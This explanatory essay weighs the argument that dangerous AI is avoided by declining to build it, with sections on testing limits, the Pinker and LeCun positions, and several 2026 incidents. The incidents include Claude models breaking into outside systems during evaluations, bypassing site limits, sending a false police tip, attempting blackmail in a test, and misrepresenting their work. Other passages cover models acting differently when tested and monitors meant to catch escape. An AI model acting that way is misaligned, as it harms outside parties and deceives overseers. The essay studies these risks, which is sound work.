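# Can dangerous AI be avoided by declining to build it?

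## The argument that nobody will build an AI known to be unsafe

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the systems they are developing could one day cause a catastrophe. Some who doubt it argue that engineers build AI on purpose and test what they build, so they would not build a system that looked dangerous. Dangerous AI here means a system that could cause catastrophic harm, especially by acting against its makers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. If the argument is sound, ordinary caution is enough to prevent such systems, and governments and safety researchers have little left to do about them. Its best-known defenders are the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun.

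### What Pinker and LeCun have said

Pinker made this argument in 2019, near the end of *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay about prophecies of technological doom. He allowed that anyone can imagine a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, always on, tamperproof and in control of everything. His remedy was "Don't build one." He did not rely much on this remark, because he had already given several reasons to doubt that an AI would ever seize power. Intelligence, he wrote, is the ability to find means to a goal, and the goal comes from elsewhere. Humans want to dominate because natural selection made them competitive, and a designed machine need not share that trait. He added that knowledge takes time to gather, one domain at a time, so no system will suddenly become omniscient, and that a machine that sought power would remain a brain in a vat unless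 people gave it control of factories and infrastructure.

Pinker also addressed a subtler worry, that a system might cause disaster by pursuing a badly stated goal, for instance by flooding a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. He called such stories self-refuting because they require engineers gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world untested, and a machine not intelligent enough to understand what its instructions meant. He argued that engineers develop real technology in small steps, testing it before use and correcting it afterwards. He added that rich societies have become obsessed with safety, and that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their twentieth-century peaks.

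LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He made the most quoted version of the argument at a press event in Paris in June 2023, which Taylor (2023) covered in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. LeCun conceded that machines would eventually outsmart people, but said they would still run in a data centre that people could shut down, and "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, he added that nobody would have built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests and put a thousand people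 aboard. TIME's editors noted that the trial and error that made flying safe killed thousands of passengers. Societies could recover from those crashes and learn from them, which a catastrophe on the largest scale would not allow.

In a later public conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun described future systems that receive an objective and a set of guardrails and, by construction, can only pursue the objective within the guardrails. He said that designing the guardrails was "not a solved problem" but was feasible. He thought an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as one's next jetliner was to blow up. He also said that human-level AI would arrive by degrees, after systems at the level of a rat or a cat, which would leave time to make it safe.

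In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him (NDTV, *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI*). LeCun opposed the call. At a press conference in Seoul on October 12, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

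LeCun was equally unconcerned in July, when OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him calling such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents should have been in sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments, but the sandboxes were leaky and "horribly designed". By his own account, then, a leading AI company made a bad engineering mistake about containment. That fits poorly with his older remark, which Muehlhauser reproduced, that dangerous AI would take many stupid engineering mistakes and no regard for safety, like a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes.

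In September 2026 Pinker conceded more in an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 20%. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker still thinks that people exaggerate the risk of extinction. But he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. The first admission removes one of the reasons he gave in 2019, that AI handled only narrow tasks without step-by-step reasoning. Alexander complained in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker had doubted further progress at each generation of models. The second admission weakens Pinker's argument more, because the essay relied on companies testing anything before they put it to use.

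### Three claims in the same words

"Don't build one" is an instruction, while "You just don't build it" could be advice or a forecast of what engineers will do. People who repeat either phrase may mean that we ought not to build dangerous AI, that we will not build it, or that no further policy is therefore needed. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

Hardly anyone disputes that we ought not to build an AI known to be unsafe. Nate Soares, who discussed his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, presses the point much harder than Pinker or LeCun. He holds that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone no matter who made it, and he argues for stopping because he fears that developers, left to themselves, will carry on. Soares, who is alarmed, and LeCun, who is calm, can both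 hold that nobody should build an unsafe AI, but they disagree about whether anyone will.

A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, a record of LeCun's exchanges in April 2023, also distinguishes "we will see the threat and stop" from "there is no threat". LeCun tends to say both. The commenter points out that the first claim is a reason to want good measurement of risk and institutions that can slow development when the risk is large.

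People often refrain from dangerous projects because a law forbids them or makes them expensive, so a prediction that they will hold back may depend on having rules and doesn't show that rules are unnecessary. Pinker's and LeCun's favourite examples both involve regulation. Pinker credits the fall in accidental death rates to governments as well as engineers, who studied the statistics and introduced countless regulations and design changes. When Thompson objected that aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries in the world, LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis and driving assistance also needs testing and government authorisation. He said chatbots are exempt because the risk of major harm from them is small. In an earlier interview that Gizmodo carried, he said that most companies simply maximise profits, that rules and laws keep the economy from going haywire, and that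 the same would be true of AI.

LeCun therefore objects to rules that hold back research and open publication, not to all rules. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at a technology fair in June 2026 he accused Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal, and said it was "medieval" obscurantism to block the technology as dangerous. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) notes that he fears regulatory capture, the bending of rules to suit dominant firms, more than extinction. Pinker's letter asks for careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. The Korea Times' October editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) doubts the extinction scenarios but still urges the US Congress to require disclosure of dangerous capabilities and clarify who is liable for harm. So people can doubt that AI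 will cause a catastrophe without concluding that builders' prudence is enough.

### How companies build a frontier model

What declining to build a dangerous AI would involve depends on how companies make one. Most frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, are large language models. These are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with an enormous number of adjustable values called parameters. The developer first trains the network on vast quantities of text, adjusting the parameters until it assigns good probabilities to the next word. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes the refinements that follow. Experts write sample answers for further training. The model also produces many outputs, people rate them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the good ones more likely. When the output is a program or a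 mathematical proof, a computer can check it instead.

Developers select for a model's behaviour rather than writing its aims line by line, and they get whatever inner workings produce that behaviour. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend, which requires neither malice nor a wish to rule. If goals are separate from intelligence, as Pinker himself assumes, a system can understand what its developers wanted without being disposed to do it. His reply that a truly intelligent system would understand what people meant therefore does not settle the matter.

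LeCun acknowledges that this kind of training has limits. He told Manyika that developers can fine-tune a model on common questions, but there is always a long tail of prompts outside the training set, where a system that seemed brilliant suddenly produces nonsense. He was talking about stupidity rather than danger, but in both cases good behaviour on familiar inputs is weak evidence of good behaviour on unfamiliar ones. He proposes a different architecture. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe by design rather than by fine-tuning, as language models are. His new company, AMI Labs, is still trying to invent such systems. Today's frontier models are not safe by design, though he said in Seoul that fine-tuning can keep them from giving dangerous answers.

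After training a model, developers test it with sets of questions and simulated tasks, and have specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour. Outside evaluators sometimes take part. A system is deployed when it leaves testing and gains influence on the world, including through use inside the company that made it. This internal use matters. In his September essay, Amodei attributed the recent acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The company may then release the model to outsiders. It can sell access while keeping the parameters on its own servers, which lets it withdraw the service later. It can also publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but it cannot then recall those copies.

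In late 2026 few organisations can do all this at the frontier. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceX AI in the United States, and several laboratories in China, which lead among open-weight models. The main barriers are computing power, money and skilled staff, but newcomers can raise the money. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first large funding round, for an approach that LeCun hopes may lead "all the way to human intelligence". Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India also have national models, but these are some way behind the frontier.

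### Where a builder can stop

A builder who wants to avoid making or releasing a dangerous system can stop at any of four points. The points differ in what the builder can know by then and in what remains after the builder stops.

| The builder declines to | Grounds available for the decision | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| research the method | theory and guesswork | nothing new, unless others find the method |
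| train the model | theory, and the behaviour of smaller models | the method and the smaller models |
| deploy the model | tests on the finished model | a trained model in storage, which someone could steal or later switch on |
| release the model | tests, and experience of using it in-house | a model at work inside the company |

The fullest evidence that a model is dangerous comes from testing it, which developers can do only once they have built it. To stop before training, they have to act on a prediction. Pinker, with "Don't build one", and LeCun, in his remark of June 2023, both promise that developers will stop that early. LeCun had promised less in the April exchanges, where he wrote that the worst that could happen was that developers would fail to find a way to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them". A dangerous system would then still be on a company's servers, and safety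 would depend on the company's security and on whether the people in charge hold to their decision.

The best-known cases of restraint fall in the last two rows. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* describes how Anthropic reportedly withheld its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns, and The Korea Times mentions that OpenAI held back a model in the autumn of 2026. Both companies had finished training. Anthropic judged Mythos risky enough to hold back, but LeCun, a founder of the field, dismissed the affair as "self-delusion". Their disagreement shows that "realising" a system is unsafe may require a judgement that experts dispute. The Hugging Face incident makes the table's rows even harder to separate, since those agents did their damage from an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

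### The three premises

Put as an argument with its parts showing, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Builders will know that a system is dangerous before it can do serious harm (the recognition premise).
2. Builders who know that a system is dangerous will choose not to build or deploy it (the motive premise).
3. The first two premises hold for everyone able to build the system (the coverage premise).
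4. Therefore nobody will build or deploy a dangerous AI and let it do serious harm.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If one fails, a dangerous system can be released even when the other two are as true as they can be. Every builder in the world might be willing to stop at the first sign of danger, but if tests miss the danger in one system, a conscientious company could deploy it in good faith. Every builder might see the danger in time, but one might go ahead because it expects the profits for itself and most of the harm for others. Or the leading companies might all recognize danger and hold back, while a newcomer with enough computing power does neither and releases a dangerous system.

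Defenders of the argument have said most about how people would recognize that an AI is unsafe. Besides Pinker's point about testing and LeCun's about rats and cats, there is one from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom the security expert Schneier (2023) quotes in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. Brooks said that annoying machines will come first, then grumpy ones, and truly malign ones only long after that. Schneier inferred that new security risks will be visible well before they arrive. All three arguments depend on progress being gradual and on early faults resembling the later, more serious ones.

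Defenders mostly support the motive premise by appealing to common sense. LeCun seems to treat it as nearly self-evident. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* quotes him as saying in June 2025 that Amodei "is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'" (artificial general intelligence), and so must be dishonest or corrupt, or else deluded about his own superiority. The reasoning is presumably that a person who sincerely thought the work so dangerous would stop. But Amodei says he sees the danger and builds anyway, and dismissing him as insincere or deluded assumes the premise rather than supporting it. A sincere builder might also continue because he believes someone worse would otherwise build it first.

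The premise of coverage gets the least defence. Pinker writes about the safety culture of "advanced societies", which do not include everyone. LeCun's case for open research weakens the premise. He told Thompson that thirteen people built the first version of Meta's Llama model, that a team of ten to fifteen in China built DeepSeek's, and that attempts to keep ideas from rivals only delay their spread. If he is right, the argument depends on the judgement and restraint of a large number of people, and that number will grow.

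In 2023 Pinker complained that people who fear AI reason by piling one dubious assumption on another (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). The complaint applies to his side too. If each of the three premises had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The remaining 27% is the probability that builders' prudence alone fails to guarantee safety. It is not the probability of a catastrophe, because dangerous AI might prove impossible to build, or someone might contain it, and Pinker's claims about goals and LeCun's about architecture could be right even if every company were reckless.

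## Building a dangerous system without knowing it

Everyday experience supports the recognition premise, that builders will know a system is dangerous before it can do serious harm. Nobody would buy a house-cleaning robot that killed cats, so its makers would have to fix that problem before they could sell it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which nonetheless finds the risk disturbingly high. He accepts that even careless builders test a system at length and will not knowingly deploy one that plainly fails to do what they want. He worries about systems that do what their builders want throughout testing, and perhaps for a long time afterwards, but would act against them only in circumstances that have not yet come up. Builders would have to detect this fault before it had caused any trouble.

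### What builders may fail to see

Developers can fully test a model only after training it, so they may not discover a dangerous ability until they have already created it, and then only if somebody thinks to look for it. Even builders who can rely on well-tested physics sometimes misjudge what they are building. In 1954, the American Castle Bravo device exploded with about two and a half times the force its designers had predicted.

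Tests of ability also saturate when models score so near the top that the results no longer show how much more capable each one is than the last. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate research and development. Anthropic's official *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale and that its models might have stronger "covert capabilities" than the company believes. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes covert capabilities as abilities that a model does not show on ordinary benchmarks but may use in particular situations or under strong pressure.

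A model can also pass every test and then meet a situation that no test covered. Carlsmith notes that the world changes, partly because of what AI systems do in it, and that moving from a laboratory to a position of real influence changes a system's circumstances. Tests are also narrower than use in more ordinary ways. Anthropic has said that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it." Its advice to other developers, which Ryan describes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, includes a warning that people extract harmful information by gradual escalation. A model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth, and a test made of single questions would miss that. Scores can also change depending on whether the questions are multiple-choice or open-ended.

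Better understanding would reduce the dependence on tests. Engineers can predict how a bridge will behave under untested loads because they designed it part by part from physical principles. Developers who train a neural network have no such design to reason from. Interpretability researchers are trying to work out what happens inside these networks, but Carlsmith points out that a company can train and sell a larger model without waiting for them. He doesn't claim that people must fully understand a technology to make it safe. How much engineers have relied on first principles rather than trial and error is a historical question, and he suspects that biology would supply some instructive cases. He also doubts that understanding the mechanism would be enough for a system whose planning was much more sophisticated than a human's.

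Wishful judgement can also hide danger. The people who decide whether a warning sign is serious usually have something to gain from deciding that it is not. Without lying, they can stop looking once the results are reassuring, or accept an innocent explanation of a bad result too quickly. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, about a letter it sent to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic attributed several cases of its AI model, Claude, hacking into outsiders' computers to a badly configured test environment, and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter, and Amodei conceded that it could have handled the matter better. The environment was badly configured, but that explanation was incomplete in a way that happened to suit the company. In its own later assessment,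 Anthropic also blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in the models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*.

Finally, a model may behave well because people are testing it. Carlsmith observes that aeroplanes don't try to look safer than they are, but a system that makes plans and understands its own situation might have reason to. If its aims differ from its makers' and it can pursue them better once deployed, behaving well during testing serves those aims. The testers then see the same behaviour they would see from a system that shared their aims.

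Carlsmith mentions a primitive case that involved no planning. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was breeding simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they reproduced, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted those that reproduced faster than their parents. This selected for passing the test, and the organisms evolved to stop reproducing during it and start again outside it. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up reproduction, so some of the fast ones still passed.

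It is harder to tell whether anything similar affects today's models. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes an experiment at a fictional company in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of a scenario that left it few alternatives. Several later Claude models did not attempt blackmail in any run. Anthropic cautioned that prior knowledge of the test might have influenced this result, and that the result did not guarantee safety in other situations. We would expect a score of zero if the models had lost the tendency, but also if they had merely learned to recognise a famous test. Anthropic accepts in its *Risk Report* that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than it believes.

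### Harm before anyone decides to deploy

Carlsmith distinguishes failures that occur before deployment from those that occur after. Other things equal, an early failure is better, because developers have more control over a system in the laboratory and can deliberately provoke bad behaviour there. But if they do not notice the failure, the system will probably keep misbehaving once it has more influence. A sufficiently capable system might also break out of its test environment and gain influence that nobody chose to give it, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment. And a system may behave well throughout testing, without pretence, but go wrong later because deployment brings inputs and opportunities that the tests did not include.

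In 2026 several of Anthropic's models came close to unintentional deployment. The company was running hacking exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular, in which a model attacks a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business with the same name as the fictional target, obtained credentials and reached a live database. Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks, adds stronger AI safety* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, where 15 real systems downloaded it in about an hour.

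The oldest case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media reports that the model had accidentally broken the machine it was supposed to attack and tried eight times to abandon the exercise. Unable to leave, it looked for other ways to finish, broke into an outside organisation's computer, gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information. Only 1% of its recorded reasoning blocks included the possibility that the computer might belong to an unrelated party.

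People had connected these models to the internet by mistake, so the models did not break out of anything. They used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of them was seeking power. The delay in discovering the incidents matters more for the recognition premise. Anthropic began to review its transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, but the earliest of the three incidents it then found dated from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the company's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of transcripts. The company discovered the January break-in only in August, while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts,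 had Claude read the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. That is fairly reassuring, although a search that relies on Claude may share some of Claude's blind spots.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers milder conduct on real websites, including some that belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. The company sorted the cases into four groups, in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should not have, worked around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool.

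Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes each case. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to complete the calculation there. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy either failed to load or closed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. One case arose during ordinary work, when a company researcher was using Mythos 5. The model found that a state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token, and it used one to query a database without paying. Anthropic described most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that the model worked around an obstacle when it should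 have stopped.

On July 18 Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up examples of using web pages and carry them out. The instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが"軽微な違反"をやりたい放題*, told the police on October 8. The department called the delay unacceptable.

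Anthropic judged that the October cases had minimal real-world impact, much less severe than that of the earlier break-ins. It also traced part of the problem to its own training. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools, so it had unintentionally encouraged some of this behaviour.

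LeCun could fairly reply, as he did about OpenAI's agents, that better engineering would have prevented all of it. But the recognition premise is that builders will know in time, and Anthropic learned what its models had done to outsiders only weeks or months later. This happened at a company whose safety culture Mowshowitz considers relatively strong, though inadequate. The damage was small, but not because Anthropic detected the problem promptly.

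### No single moment to decline

A builder can decline to train a model, to deploy it or to release it, but in practice these decisions overlap. Carlsmith treats deployment as a single point for simplicity, but says it is often a process in which people make many separate decisions, each giving a system somewhat more influence. With Mythos, for example, Amodei says in a reply reprinted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic first had models of this class in February, offered them to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, and made them generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards. The August *Risk Report* also covers an unreleased "Model 2", slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, which the company was already using internally. Waiting until public release to ask whether such models are safe would be too late, because they are already in use by then.

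METR has changed its practice for this reason. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising, for risks from misalignment, than the usual assessment of one model when it is publicly deployed. Anthropic does review a model before deploying it internally, which gives it an earlier chance to say no.

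Gradual progress may leave time for safety work, as LeCun expects, but it makes it harder to choose which model to refuse to build when each one is only a little more capable than one that did no great harm. Companies try to address this by setting capability thresholds in advance, which works only if people can tell when a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on unusually broad access to the company's private data. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

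People may also give a system more opportunities because it is useful. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than people, confine them to a laboratory and reward them with food for solving problems. In a pandemic, it would be hard to refuse the chimpanzees' vaccine designs. Other people would want their help with clean energy, business strategy or an election, and each request might look reasonable by itself. Even if the chimpanzees' good conduct in the laboratory was genuine, they would end up with opportunities that no one had ever tested them with.

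### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low in February. ITmedia links the change to behaviour in deliberately extreme tests. Mythos 5 gave misleading impressions of how well it had done its work, and it shut down a rival when several agents competed for resources in a shared environment. Anthropic saw bad signs and raised its estimate, as we would expect if the recognition premise is true.

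The company argues that the risk was nevertheless low. It says that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm. It thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, citing its experience with earlier models, its experiments with adversarially designed training, the details of how it trained the current models, and its tests of the resulting models. It also argues that monitoring and other barriers would probably limit the damage if misalignment appeared only in certain contexts. The report includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

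METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report in October for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but removed none. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

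The reason for the agreement matters as much as the agreement itself, because if a model is safe only because it is too weak to do catastrophic harm, its safety is little evidence that a stronger successor would be safe. A finding of low risk is informative only to the extent that the same methods would have produced a different finding if the risk were high. The METR researchers concluded that Anthropic's evidence would not have shown a greater danger if there were one, though they did not conclude that the danger was greater than the company supposed. METR had raised a comparable objection in the spring, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's previous report did not adequately support the claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

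### What imperfect tests let through

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the quality of the tests matters. Suppose that 10% of candidate models are dangerous, and that tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fail 5% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 20 of the 100 dangerous models would pass, along with 855 of the 900 safe ones. About 2.3% of the 875 models that pass would then be dangerous.

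The risk grows as companies release more models, even if that result looks good for any one of them. If a share *p* of the passing models is dangerous, and each is dangerous or safe independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 is dangerous is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰, or about 37% when *p* is 2.3%. The table also shows the results for worse tests and for no test.

| | Tests catch 80% of dangerous models | Tests catch 20% | No tests |
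|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass, per 1,000 candidates | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 | 900 |
| Share of passing models that are dangerous | 2.3% | 8.6% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one among 20 that pass | 37% | 83% | 88% |

Tests that catch only a fifth of the dangerous models are barely better than no tests, though a company that relied on them could cite a record of passed tests. To reduce the chance of at least one dangerous model among 20 to 1%, tests would have to catch about 99.6% of the dangerous ones.

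The independence assumption is doubtful. Developers use similar methods and data, and often similar tests, so if one dangerous model gets through, others probably will too. This correlation makes it less likely that any of the 20 models is dangerous. In the extreme case, where all 20 are alike, the chance falls to 2.3%, but if one is dangerous, all 20 are. The average number of dangerous models is about 0.46 whether the models are independent or all alike.

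Repeated testing makes a dangerous model more likely to pass. Suppose the model fails a test, and its developers adjust it without removing the danger and then test it again. If it has an independent 20% chance of passing each test, it has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three.

Nobody knows the real values, but developers can estimate how much their tests catch by deliberately training flawed models and trying to find the flaws. Anthropic seems to cite roughly this kind of evidence when it appeals to adversarially designed training. The detection rate for deliberate flaws may not hold for accidental ones, and it may be lowest for the most capable systems if they can recognise a test. The percentages measure failures to recognise a dangerous model, not catastrophes, since such a model may never encounter the circumstances in which it would cause harm.

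### Problems that leaders can see and problems they cannot

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, divides safety problems by who can understand them. Some are legible to company leaders and government policymakers, who are therefore unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, until those problems are solved. Others are illegible, meaning that leaders don't know about them or don't grasp why they matter, and so will go ahead without solving them. Dai more or less accepts what Pinker and LeCun say about legible problems. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model after poor results in alignment tests fits this pattern.

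He concludes that if visible problems are what makes leaders wait, researchers who solve them remove the reason for waiting, and the system may go into use sooner with its hidden problems intact. It might be more valuable to work on the hidden problems, or to make them visible. One critic distrusted this kind of argument, which treats an improvement as bad because of how other people will respond to it. The same reasoning could discourage almost any useful work, and the usual answer is to do the good thing and deal with the bad response separately.

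Another objection is to Dai's starting point. Even visible problems might not stop deployment, because people under the right incentives can be remarkably good at failing to notice or understand them. If so, whether a problem counts as visible depends partly on whether those in charge want to see it, and the recognition premise can't be judged entirely apart from the motive premise.

Some problems are easy to understand and still go unnoticed. The commentary on Anthropic's August report mentions an eleven-month gap in a classifier, here a program that checks whether people are using a model for help with chemical and biological weapons. Any executive could have understood the fault, but the company had not noticed it. Developers can also turn a visible problem into a hidden one by treating the symptom. In Carlsmith's example, trainers penalise a system for lying. This may teach it not to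 lie, or only to avoid lies they would detect, and the training itself gives it information about which lies those are.

### When small failures teach caution

Defenders of the argument have a good answer to much of this: builders don't need to foresee danger if they can learn from small accidents. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, argued roughly that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic, and they presumably won't go ahead with systems that keep failing in confusing ways. Brooks reasons similarly about annoying machines.

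Anthropic's conduct after the summer break-ins supports this. The company paused external hacking tests for about a month, moved high-risk exercises into stronger isolation and, according to Business Today, redirected about 150 product engineers to security work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October findings, the company cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards were reliable. When it tested its detection and blocking tools on the incidents it had reported, they stopped every one, but the test covered only incidents it already knew about.

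Carlsmith agrees that there will probably be such "warning shots", since weaker systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where people will catch them. But he doubts that this is enough, because people may recognise a problem and fail to solve it. More capable systems are also better at predicting what their overseers will notice, so visible misbehaviour may become rarer as abilities grow, even if the underlying fault remains. Builders could then easily conclude that their remedies had worked, or that the early trouble had come from the limited ability of older models.

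People also have to learn the lesson in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) expresses this as a gap, *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), where the first term is what AI systems can do at time *t* and the second is people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever AI abilities grow faster than control. The paper acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed unit and that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, so the formula helps in thinking about the problem but can't be used to measure it. The speed at which AI abilities are growing is partly known, however. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified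 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, if people take six months to learn a lesson, these models will have improved in that time as much as they used to in a year.

Small failures therefore teach caution when people notice them quickly, when they have the same cause as the larger failures to come, and when there is time to fix that cause before the next system arrives. The break-ins of 2026 partly met these conditions. The transcripts recorded them in full, and they resulted from specific mistakes that engineers could fix, such as unsealed test environments. But Anthropic's review began with hacking tests that were supposed to be offline and only later reached tests in which models used the live web, so the false police tip, sent five days before the review started, went undiscovered for more than two months. Faults of this kind can still be fixed after a slow investigation,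 but a slow response to a highly capable misaligned system might come too late. Carlsmith compares such a system to an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory, because it may copy itself and become harder to stop as it spreads.

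## Whether a builder who knows the risk will hold back

The motive premise is that a builder who learns in time that a system is dangerous will choose not to build or deploy it. Competition can push companies into risks they would otherwise avoid, so the fairest test of the premise is a builder with no rivals.

### What an unsafe product costs its maker

Carlsmith begins his chapter on deployment with the case for restraint. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, he writes, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to die in crashes all the time. Similarly, a company has little to sell if its AI misreads or ignores instructions. Caution can even go too far. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars will be very safe by the time they are common, and perhaps safer than they need to be, since less safe ones could have replaced worse human drivers sooner.

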